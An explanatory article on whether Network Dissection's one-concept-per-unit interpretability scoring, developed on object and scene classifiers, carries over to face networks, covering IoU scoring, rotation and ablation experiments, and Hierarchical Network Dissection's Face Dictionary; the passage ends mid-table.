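# Whether one-concept-per-unit interpretability metrics carry over from object and scene classifiers to face networks

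## How Network Dissection names a unit, and what a face network is

Network Dissection is a method for identifying what individual units in an image network respond to and naming each one in ordinary words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed it on networks that classify objects or scenes. In the scene networks, they found units that respond to dogs, trains or airplanes, although the training labels named only the kind of place. Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2021), in *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, called it one of the most popular approaches of its kind and said that nobody had yet explored its use on networks that make inferences about faces.

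The same measurement carries over to face networks in part. A street photograph shows cars, trees and people in different places, so a score based on overlapping areas can tell them apart. On a face, a mouth, a smile and lipstick occupy the same area, and age has no area at all. With a dictionary of labelled faces, an investigator can score units against cheeks and beards much as against lamps, and some units do follow a single facial attribute. But one word per unit fits faces badly, and concepts without an area need a different kind of score. Recognition networks also spread identity, gender and viewpoint over many units, so a search through units one at a time can miss them. Part of the problem is not specific to faces, since one label per unit is already a simplification for objects and scenes.

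### Units and activation maps

The networks discussed here are convolutional, meaning that their layers slide small filters across the image or across the previous layer's output. At each position, a filter produces one number, which is high when the patch beneath it resembles the pattern the filter learned in training. Each filter is one unit (a "channel" in much of the literature), and the grid of numbers it produces for an image is its activation map. AlexNet, which Bau and colleagues used in many of their tests, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer. Early layers respond mostly to colours and textures. Units that respond to whole objects and their parts appear near the end, where the maps are coarse and each position covers a large part of the image.

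An activation map shows where in an image a unit responds, and a person who looks at enough of these maps can often guess what the unit responds to. Network Dissection replaces this guess with a score by treating each unit as if it were meant to outline one kind of thing in photographs, and measuring how well it outlines each kind of thing in a large dictionary.

### From activation map to label

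The dictionary is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing image collections and sorted its concepts into six kinds:

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | marked pixels |
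| Material | 32 | 1,703 | marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | every pixel, labelled automatically |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the method, gives a total of 1,197 concepts for the whole dictionary. The rows add up to more than that, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind. The compilers merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", removed 29 overly general words ("machine" for a car), and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels, so the method allowed overlapping concepts from the start. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

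The investigator then runs every Broden image through the network and records the activation maps. No training is needed. For each unit *k* the next step is to find a threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation $a_k$ exceeds at only one position in two hundred, taken over all positions in all images:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has its own threshold, so units with large raw values have no advantage over units with small ones. The activation maps are coarser than the labelled images, so the method enlarges them to the same size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between grid points. The pixels at or above the threshold form a mask $M_k(x)$, the region of image *x* where the unit activates strongly.

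The last step compares this mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that Broden's annotators marked as concept *c*. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together, with both areas summed over the data set before the division:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run only over images with at least one label of the same kind as *c*. Otherwise a photograph with no labeled parts would count against every unit that responds to parts.

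Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels in total, horses cover 3,000 pixels, and the two share 400. Together they cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit passes as a horse detector, though 600 of its 1,000 pixels lie on something else. An overlap of 154 pixels would have been enough. Now suppose dogs cover 2,000 pixels and share 280 with the unit. Their IoU is 280/2,720, or 0.10, which also passes, but the method labels the unit "horse" because it reports the concept with the highest IoU.

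Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by counting its unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects, so ten dog units add one to the count.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 looks lenient. Bau and colleagues defend it by saying that other values change how many units qualify in every network but leave the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any particular label. Still, a unit with a low IoU can be selective for its concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier scored 0.09 for "airplane" under a revised version of the method. The unit's peak activation alone was enough to sort photographs from a different collection into airplanes and other objects with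 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best units score much higher, and Zhou and colleagues report detectors for buses and airplanes above 0.25.

The activation threshold has more influence on the labels than the cut-off does. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, two units that responded selectively to paintings and to horses at the strict setting of 0.005 were both labelled "brown" at looser settings. Strict thresholds favour small, specific concepts, while looser ones allow larger, more general concepts to qualify. At the strict setting, a unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, so if a concept covers a quarter of them, even a unit that fires only within the concept can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.25, or 0.02. If the same images are used to set the threshold and compute the score, no concept that fills more than an eighth of the total picture area can pass the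 0.04 cut-off.

IoU has held up well against rival measures. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested eighteen ways of scoring a label for a unit, and IoU was one of five that passed both of their sanity checks. The checks require a score to fall when half of a concept's labels are deleted at random, and when extra labels make the concept too broad. In their example, a unit fires on the three pets among six animal pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". Two common alternatives don't single out "pet". The share of the unit's firing that falls on the concept is also perfect for "animal", and the share of the concept that sets off the unit is also perfect for "dog" and "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the checks necessary but not sufficient for a good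 measure. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that any difficulty with faces comes from a badly chosen formula for overlap.

### One label, one region, one unit

Network Dissection's labels rest on three assumptions: that a unit can be given one label, that the concept occupies a region of the image, and that a single unit is the right place to look for that concept. A face network can violate one of these assumptions without violating the others.

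Giving each unit a single label is only a reporting rule. Network Dissection computes an IoU for every pair of unit and concept. Bau and colleagues write that "one unit might be the detector for multiple concepts", and that they choose the top-ranked one for their analysis. Anyone could also report a unit's second and third concepts without changing the measurement. Bau and colleagues kept the rule in their 2020 revision, in which they raised the share of "on" positions to 1%, used a trained segmentation model instead of human annotators to mark the concepts, and enlarged the list to 1,825 concepts.

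The 2017 paper gives examples of responses that the rule leaves out of a unit's label. In layer 4e of GoogLeNet, one of the scene classifiers, unit 225 responds to horses and dogs, and unit 759 responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The project's website, *Network Dissection* by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, lists unit 759 with an IoU of 0.144 in a display of house, dog, train, plant and airplane units. That score is more than three times the cut-off, but the label and score don't show that the unit also responds to ellipsoids.

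Bau and colleagues describe such units as responding to generalisations of a concept, which is one possible reading. Unit 225 may respond to a single broader property, such as being a large four-legged animal, for which the best available word is too narrow. Or it may respond to two things, only one of which is reported. The pet example illustrates the first case. Without "pet" in the dictionary, the same unit is labelled "dog" with a fairly high score of 0.67. The top score cannot distinguish between these readings, and it depends on the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving "the corner of a room" as a concept missing from Broden and a wooden stool's leg as one finer than any it contains.

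The assumption that a concept occupies a region is a stronger one, because the formula needs a set of pixels, $L_c(x)$, to intersect. Scenes and textures in Broden have no outline of their own, so their labels cover the entire picture. This is workable for a scene with 38 images in a very large collection. It works much less well for a concept like apparent age, because each of a few age groups would cover a large share of all the pictures and run into the ceiling on IoU described above.

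Bau and colleagues expected that a concept would often line up with a combination of several units, and cited earlier work that had found this. They still measured units one by one because they wanted to know how far a network separates concepts into individual units, not whether it has the information at all. A layer may distinguish horses from dogs perfectly without having a unit for either. Zhou and colleagues therefore list as one of the method's biases that it will not find a group of units that jointly represent one concept. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the units of a layer in AlexNet, most of the detectors disappeared, even though the rotation preserved all the layer's information.

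Oikarinen and colleagues use "unit" more broadly, for any part of a network that gives a single number per input, including weighted mixtures of many neurons. An investigator could score such a mixture by IoU in the same way if it had an activation map. So if a search over single filters finds no match for a facial concept, the assumption that a unit is one filter may be at fault, even if the scoring is sound.

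### Networks trained on faces

Face networks come in two main kinds, and they differ in what their makers train them to put out.

A recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its embedding, such that two photographs of one person give nearby lists and photographs of different people give distant ones. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, set the pattern at Google with embeddings of 128 numbers. They trained on sets of three images: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Writing $f$ for the embedding, training pushes towards

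$$\|f(a) - f(p)\|^2 + 0.2 < \|f(a) - f(n)\|^2$$

so that the stranger ends up farther away than the second picture of the same person by a fixed margin. To decide whether two photographs show one person, the system checks whether the squared distance between their embeddings falls below a threshold. The training set held between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people, and the system reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard test.

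The labels in this training give only each person's identity, with none for noses, beards or age. If a recognition network develops a unit for beards, it does so because beards help to tell people apart, roughly as a scene classifier develops a unit for lamps because lamps help to tell scenes apart.

The other kind of face network, the attribute network, outputs a judgement about the face, such as an age in years, an apparent gender, an expression, or whether the person is smiling. Teotia and colleagues examined networks for age, gender, smiling and rated beauty, along with two for recognition. An attribute network's training labels directly name a facial concept, so a unit that responds to smiling in a smile classifier is unsurprising, as is a dog unit in a network that sorts dogs from cats. Units that respond to concepts other than the labelled one are more informative.

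Network Dissection can score only some layers of a face recognition network. One version of FaceNet takes an image of 220 by 220 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has 256 units, each with an activation map of 14 by 14 positions. Fully connected layers follow, which have no spatial grid, and the network outputs an embedding of 128 numbers. Network Dissection can score the 256 convolutional units because they have activation maps, but not the elements of the embedding, which have only one value per photograph.

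The embedding's elements also seem less likely than convolutional units to represent single concepts, because the training objective depends only on distances, and rotating all embeddings together leaves every distance unchanged. An embedding in which one element tracks beards therefore meets the objective as well as one that spreads beards over all 128 elements. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports results consistent with this. When one network's embeddings were used to search among another's, the right person came first less than 1% of the time on average, and same-person pairs could be told from different-person pairs no better than by chance. Fitting a linear map from one space to the other raised the area under the curve for telling pairs apart (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) to between 0.955 and 0.987 on three test collections. The networks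 had evidently arranged much the same information along different axes. This does not prove that no single element has a meaning, and it leaves open what the convolutional layers do, but it makes individual elements a poor place to start looking for concepts.

The photographs differ from Broden's even more than the training tasks do. Before a face reaches the network, other software finds it, cuts it out and usually moves it into a standard position. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critical essay on facial recognition, describes a current system that locates a face and five landmarks in a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values, produces an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels, converts the crop to an embedding of 512 numbers, and computes one similarity score. Expression recognition uses a similar process. According to the survey *Facial Expression Recognition in the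 Deep Learning Era* (2026), alignment removes differences in head pose, position and scale to help the network detect the movement of facial muscles. *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026), however, treats only face detection as indispensable for reading expressions, and alignment as a large help. Schroff and colleagues used tight crops, adjusting only scale and position.

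The network's input is therefore a picture of one object, with the eyes, nose and mouth in nearly the same places every time. This weakens the evidence that an IoU provides. Most Broden images contain no dog, and a unit that fires in those images enlarges the union and lowers its score, so a high IoU for "dog" means that the unit mostly doesn't fire when there is no dog. But almost every face has a mouth, almost always at the same height in the crop. A unit that responds to the shadow under the lower lip, or to the skin just above the upper one, will overlap the mouth's outline in many images, and there are few images without a mouth to reveal the error. Beards and eyeglasses appear on only some faces, which helps, but each also has a usual place, which it shares with other concepts in the dictionary.

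## What experiments on object and scene classifiers found

A unit can score above the cut-off and still not be worth naming. People might find that the word doesn't describe what the unit responds to, a random mixture of units might score just as well, or the network might not use the unit when it classifies. Experiments on object and scene classifiers have addressed all three concerns, with better results for some than for others.

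### Human ratings of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels on AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They already had human descriptions of its units from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers. For each unit, three people had each written a short phrase describing the image patches that activated it most. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if the three disagreed, the one its writer was most confident about. New raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged whether the phrase was valid, and units whose phrase passed counted as interpretable.

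For each interpretable unit, raters saw fifteen images with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given word or short phrase described most of those regions. According to Zhou and colleagues, the human phrases and the method's labels appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which were which. The table gives the results for the five convolutional layers, from the one nearest the input (conv1) to the last (conv5).

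| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages refer to interpretable units only. At conv5, 71% of the 194 interpretable units is about 138, a little over half of all units in the layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to the dictionary, whose colours and textures fit only a minority of the units there. At conv5 the labels did best for scenes (86%, against 81% for the human phrases) and worst for textures (39% against 96%), though there were only 21 scene units and 23 texture units. For the 114 object units the figures were 75% and 90%. Some of the disagreement is more about wording than substance. For example, the method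 labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

Raters saw only a unit's strongest responses, so the ratings do not show how often the unit fires on something else or fails to fire when the object is present. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined these errors in AlexNet, and then in units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as object detectors. Even the most selective AlexNet units missed many examples of their object, fired on many images without it, or both. The paper concludes that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

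That conclusion is compatible with the 85.6% balanced accuracy of the airplane unit described earlier, because balanced accuracy averages the success rate on airplanes and the success rate on everything else, however rare airplanes are. Suppose both rates were 85.6%. ImageNet, used in that test, has 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes. In a set with one picture from each class, the unit would catch 1.7 of the 2 airplanes on average and fire on about 144 other pictures. It carries a good deal of information about airplanes but would be very unreliable at picking them out. When Network Dissection calls a unit a "detector", the term supports only the claim that the unit carries information about a concept.

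The rating test would be easier to pass for the wrong reason with faces. Fifteen highlighted mouths fit the label "mouth", but they also fit "smile" and "lipstick" if all fifteen people happen to be smiling and wearing lipstick.

### Units against random directions

At each position of the image, the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 give 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other direction in this space corresponds to a weighted mixture of units. Each mixture has its own activation map, so Network Dissection can score it the same way it scores a single unit.

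Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, reported finding no difference between single high-level units and random mixtures of them. They compared the pictures that most activated each and judged by eye how well the pictures belonged together. If they were right, most directions match concepts, the space as a whole holds the meaning, and units match concepts only because any set of axes would. Bau and colleagues took this as the default hypothesis. Their alternative was that few directions match a concept and that training aligns those directions with the units.

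To decide between the two, they rotated the axes. They filled a 256 by 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and made its columns perpendicular and of length one, a procedure that makes every rotation equally likely. Multiplying the layer's output $f(x)$ by the resulting matrix $Q$ gives 256 new "units", each a mixture of all the old ones with weights of typically about 1/16. The rotation loses nothing, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^{\mathsf T}$ undoes it. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, then

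$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} r), \qquad r = Q f(x)$$

defines a network that works on the rotated layer and gives the same answer as the original for every image.

If one unit, $d$, fires only on dogs and another, $l$, fires only on lamps, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with $(d + l)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(l - d)/\sqrt{2}$. The sum fires on both dogs and lamps, so it matches neither label well, while the difference still fires only on lamps. Adding and subtracting the new units recovers $d$ and $l$, so the pair holds as much information as before but has one fewer clean detector.

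The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and the count fell steadily as the angle of rotation grew. If concepts lay in most directions, rotation should have changed which concepts turned up but left their number about the same. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365, a scene dataset with 365 classes, and on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both networks, and fell further in the Places network, which started with more.

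The researchers also tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of the Places365 network, which had an accuracy of 50.3%, and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it, so a network can evidently classify scenes about equally well with or without nameable units.

The 2013 result may have come from judging directions by a handful of top images, which can make almost any direction look meaningful. Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture of units whose most activating patches looked like a consistent set of heads, yet its IoU over the whole dictionary was lower than that of the best head unit.

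The experiment shows that units match named concepts much more often than random directions do, but it does not compare units with the best directions. In a space with 256 axes, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. If the layer coded "horse" as a particular mixture of thirty units, a random rotation would almost certainly miss that mixture. A mixture fitted to horses could therefore match the concept much better than the best single unit without contradicting the results.

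The units' axes are plausibly special because a layer usually applies an activation function, often one that sets negative values to zero, to each unit's value separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how this breaks the symmetry between directions and can encourage a network to align its features with its units, but warns that they often fail to align. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, traces the alignment directly to the activation function and finds that the favoured axes are not always the units' axes.

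*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers that started from different random weights. Their layers matched better unit by unit before a rotation than after it, and the match weakened gradually as the rotation grew. Networks with different architectures or training sets also matched above chance. This is further evidence that unit axes are favoured, and it can't be an artefact of Broden's vocabulary because the comparison uses no human labels.

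The convolutional layers of face networks also apply activation functions unit by unit, so this reason for looking at individual units applies to them too. It applies less well to embeddings that are compared only by distance.

Some common training techniques weaken the alignment between units and concepts. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. A face network may therefore have few detectors because of how it was trained rather than because it was trained on faces.

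### What the training task contributes

The concepts that individual units detect depend on the network's training task. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's objects. Bau and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of objects, so recognising a bed, a lamp and a window helps a network classify a bedroom.

Some of the gap may come from which concepts Broden includes. Many of them come from ADE, a collection of labelled scenes. Broden also has a single concept for dogs, while ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds, so separate units for terriers and spaniels would count as only one concept.

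Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as reassembling a cut-up picture or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture units and few object units. A network trained to predict sound had some units for people and cars, which make noises. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units. Bau and colleagues proposed that units come to "represent concepts required to solve the primary task".

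The colouring network is weaker support for this hypothesis than it looks. Its task was to predict colour, so a simple reading of the hypothesis implies that it should have had colour units. It had hardly any, probably because its input contained no colour for a unit to respond to.

Retraining gives better evidence, because it changes the task while starting from the same units. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, and 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. Among those that changed, unit 15 switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and two other dog units became a horse unit and a cow unit, which are useful for recognising scenes such as "pasture" and "corral". When a scene network was retrained on ImageNet, several units became dog units. The old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture, so retraining seems to have adapted what the units already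 detected.

When Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 layer to 768 units, more unique detectors appeared, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached its capacity for separating concepts, or that scene classification may not need more of them.

The task hypothesis predicts that a smile network should have units for mouths and cheeks, and an age network should have units for wrinkles or grey hair. A recognition network should have mostly units for properties that differ between people but stay the same across photographs of one person, such as the shape of the nose or brows. It should have few units for expressions, since a person can smile in one picture and frown in another.

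A scene classifier can use the presence of a bed to distinguish a bedroom from a beach, but a face recognition network can't use the presence of a nose to identify someone, because every face has one. It needs to distinguish kinds of nose. Under the hypothesis, units are therefore more likely to represent variants of a part, such as "pointy nose", than the part itself, though a network might still need to locate noses to judge their shape. An investigator whose dictionary contains only plain face parts could miss most of what such a network has learned.

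The hypothesis is about which information a network needs, and it gives no reason to expect single units to represent that information. The rotated AlexNet solved the same task with the same information but had only a fifth as many unique detectors as the unrotated network. A face recognition network could likewise depend heavily on nose shape even if no single unit represents it.

### What happens when units are removed

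A unit that matches airplanes might still play no part in recognising airfields. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means they set the unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure what the network can no longer do.

In early work, Morcos and colleagues found that units selective for one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units did, and argued that studying them might mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the finding but showed that removing a single unit can sharply lower accuracy on particular classes. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet, overall accuracy over 365 classes fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a waterfall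 unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the units in conv5 lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, and removing a unit generally reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing a random direction did.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed units in groups from VGG-16, a larger scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each of the 365 scene classes, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of removal on separate images. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

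| Units removed | "Ski resort" against other classes | Average of such tests over 365 classes | Accuracy at naming the scene among all 365, with the units ranked for "ski resort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | not given | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 3.6 points below the intact network | 2.1% |

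Twenty of the layer's 512 units account for nearly all of its ability to recognize ski resorts. Removing them brings the network's performance on that class close to chance but hardly changes its performance on scenes in general. If only those twenty remain, the network still separates ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as before, though it can do little else. The pattern holds on average across all 365 classes.

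The result is stronger evidence for small groups of units than for single units. It also measures how much units matter to a scene class, whereas their labels name objects. Bau and colleagues connect the two by finding that units important to many classes tend to have higher IoU scores, while those important to one class or none are harder to interpret. This makes sense if, for example, a snow unit helps the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and ice rinks.

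### Whether a match shows function

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of science at Tübingen, disputes that such units represent human concepts. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he says that part of a network represents a concept if it activates when the concept is present, and if removing or altering that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network Dissection tests only the first condition, and he thinks that units do poorly even on that one.

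He bases his complaint about activation on the method's own numbers. The best units that Bau and colleagues showed in 2017 had an IoU of about 0.3, and the cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low. Even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of the dictionary's concepts match any unit. Many concepts match several units, and "airplane" matches the most, with 37.

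Some of these results are less damaging than they seem. The fixed size of a unit's mask limits its IoU with any large concept, so an IoU of 0.3 does not mean the unit is right 30% of the time. The 37 airplane units are evidence against each concept having only one unit, but they are compatible with each unit having only one concept, which is what a label means.

It is harder to explain why three quarters of the concepts in the dictionary matched no unit. In the 2020 study, similarly, units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched only 51 (15%) of the 335 object classes that the segmentation model could mark. The network may not need to detect the other objects, or it may represent each of them across many units. Neither searching single units nor removing the ones that matched can distinguish these cases. This is the central difficulty for face networks, because an investigator who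 finds no unit for age wants to know whether the network ignores age or encodes it another way.

Freiesleben finds the 2018 ablations unconvincing as evidence about function. He puts the typical loss for a class at around 8%, treats the waterfall unit as an extreme case, and reasons that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect on ResNet's ability to detect airplanes. Nobody had run that test, and he does not discuss the 2020 results, which count against his guess. In those results, removing four units lowered accuracy on the ski resort class by 17 points and removing twenty lowered it by 28, so small losses from single units are a poor guide to the effect of removing several at once.

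They do not fully meet his condition, however. Bau and colleagues chose the twenty units by their importance to the class, so one would expect removing them to do the most harm. The matching labels of the top four are suggestive, but a direct test would choose units by label alone, remove every one labelled "snow", and check whether the network gets worse only at snowy scenes.

In their ablation paper, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU scores for all the concepts, which scene class would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. They fitted it on three AlexNets and tested it on two others. It predicted the right class for 38.67% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. A unit's scores therefore carry some information about what the unit does, although its top score alone was only weakly related to how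 much accuracy fell when the unit was removed.

The other experiment, in the 2020 paper, used a network that generates pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues chose the twenty best tree units only by their IoU with trees in the generated pictures, and switched them off. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had been. This is nearly the demonstration Freiesleben asks for, but almost half of the tree area remained, and a network that generates scenes may be organised differently from one that recognises them.

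*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* applies a similar test to recognition, in a network that had learned without labels to tell any picture from any other. Silencing the units that responded selectively to faces damaged recognition in different ways from silencing those that responded selectively to scenes. The face units are selective for faces over other things, so the result has no bearing on whether a network uses nameable units to tell one face from another.

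## How Hierarchical Network Dissection scores units in face networks

Hierarchical Network Dissection, which Teotia and colleagues published in final form in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in March 2022, adapts Network Dissection to face networks. It keeps the general procedure but replaces the concept dictionary and adds scores that depend on how strongly a unit responds as well as where. It can give a unit several labels, some of them for concepts that can't be outlined in an image, such as apparent age.

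### Why the original scoring needs changes

The simplest obstacle was the vocabulary. Hardly any of Broden's scenes and objects appear in a cropped face, so a unit that responds to eyebrow shape would be labelled with whichever colour or texture fits it best. Hierarchical Network Dissection solves this with a new dictionary.

Overlap is harder to deal with. "Mouth", "lipstick" and "lip stretcher" (a muscle movement that pulls the corners of the lips sideways) all occupy the same patch of a face, and so does a smile. Suppose a unit fires on 300 pixels of a picture in which a woman wears lipstick and stretches her lips, and suppose the masks for the three concepts differ by a few pixels:

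| Concept | Pixels in the mask | Pixels shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 600 | 150 | 150/750 = 0.200 |
| Lipstick | 620 | 152 | 152/768 = 0.198 |
| Lip stretcher | 590 | 149 | 149/741 = 0.201 |

Network Dissection would label the unit "lip stretcher". A slightly different outline of the mouth would change the top-scoring concept, so on this evidence the label is close to arbitrary.

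The original formula can still separate some of these concepts because it sums over many pictures. Suppose forty of a hundred faces have lipstick, and every mouth and lipstick mask covers 600 pixels. A unit that fires in the same way on every mouth has an IoU of 0.20 with "mouth" but only 0.125 with "lipstick", since its activity on the sixty bare mouths enlarges the union. This works only if the annotators checked all hundred pictures for lipstick. It fails for concepts that nearly always occur together and for concepts whose labels come from separate collections. If one collection has labels for lip movements and another has labels for make-up, nobody knows which faces in the first lack lipstick, so those faces can't lower the score.

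Reporting every label above the cut-off would not be enough either. A unit that fires on mouths could easily exceed 0.04 for most concepts in that region, so readers would learn little from the list except that the unit responds to something around the mouth.

Global concepts have no outline to compare with a unit's activations, so the masks for a young man and an old woman are identical. Any difference between them in the network must appear in how strongly a unit responds. IoU measures this strength only indirectly, through the number of positions where the response exceeds the threshold.

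Other tools for explaining networks have similar trouble with faces. In *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2023) applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer, to three networks trained for different face tasks. It generally highlighted the centre of the face, despite differences in identity, expression and pose. In their view, adaptations of these tools succeed when they use the layout all faces share, for example by projecting results onto one standard face. Teotia and colleagues also use that layout to draw their masks and to decide which concepts compete for a unit.

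### The Face Dictionary

Teotia and colleagues' new dictionary, the Face Dictionary, has 12 global and 38 local concepts. The global concepts are subgroups of four whole-face properties, including apparent age, apparent gender and skin tone, so "male" and "female" count as two concepts. The local concepts are of three types: parts such as the left cheek, attributes such as "rosy cheeks" or "pointy nose", and action units, which are coded movements of the facial muscles, not units of a network. A figure in the paper sorts the local concepts by region of the face but lists only 37. "Smiling" is not among them, although one of the networks studied was a smile classifier. If a unit in that network responds to smiles, the method can therefore only label it with a concept that accompanies smiling.

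The pictures come from three collections. One is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for forty attributes, which *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) used to train networks. The action-unit labels probably come from EmotioNet, a set of a million photographs that an algorithm labelled, because it is the only collection of such labels in the bibliography of Teotia and colleagues.

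The dictionary's makers placed the masks for concepts such as stubble and lipstick using facial landmarks rather than outlining them by hand. Software finds the landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the mouth, and these determine where to put a Gaussian ellipse, an oval patch shaped like a two-dimensional bell curve. The mask for "5 o'clock shadow" therefore marks where stubble would be expected on a face labelled as having it. A high IoU with this mask is evidence that a unit fires in the right area on men with stubble, but it is weaker evidence than a high IoU with a hand-drawn outline of a dog, because the mask has the same shape whether the stubble is heavy, patchy or confined to the chin.

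Some labels may also be finer than anything the network has learned. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020) examined a network that told male from female faces in CelebA with 98.6% accuracy. For each attribute, the study looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with the attribute from pictures without it. All the facial hair attributes passed 80% accuracy, but maps of where in the picture each direction responded did not follow the differences between styles of facial hair. The study concluded that the network had very likely learned facial hair in general, since telling styles apart would not help it separate men from women. In a network like this, a unit labelled "5 o'clock shadow" could just as well be a unit for any beard.

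CelebA's attributes are not independent either. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* found that the last layer of its attribute network grouped them, with one group sharing colours and another sharing certain textures. A unit that responds to one of these shared traits will respond to several attributes, and it would be wrong to conclude that it has several separate functions.

### Stage I: global concepts

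For global concepts, Teotia and colleagues drop the overlap and compare how strongly a unit responds to different groups of people. For each picture *i*, they take the highest value $m_i$ anywhere in the unit's activation map. They rank the pictures by this value, so that the picture with the strongest response has the largest rank $r_i$, and multiply the rank by the value. The concept score of a subgroup *s* with $N_s$ pictures is the average of these products, and dividing it by the sum over all subgroups of the same property *G* gives a share between 0 and 1:

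$$CS_s = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i \in s} r_i\, m_i, \qquad P_s = \frac{CS_s}{\sum_{t \in G} CS_t}$$

Five invented pictures are enough to follow the calculation.

| Picture | Subgroup | Highest activation | Rank | Product |
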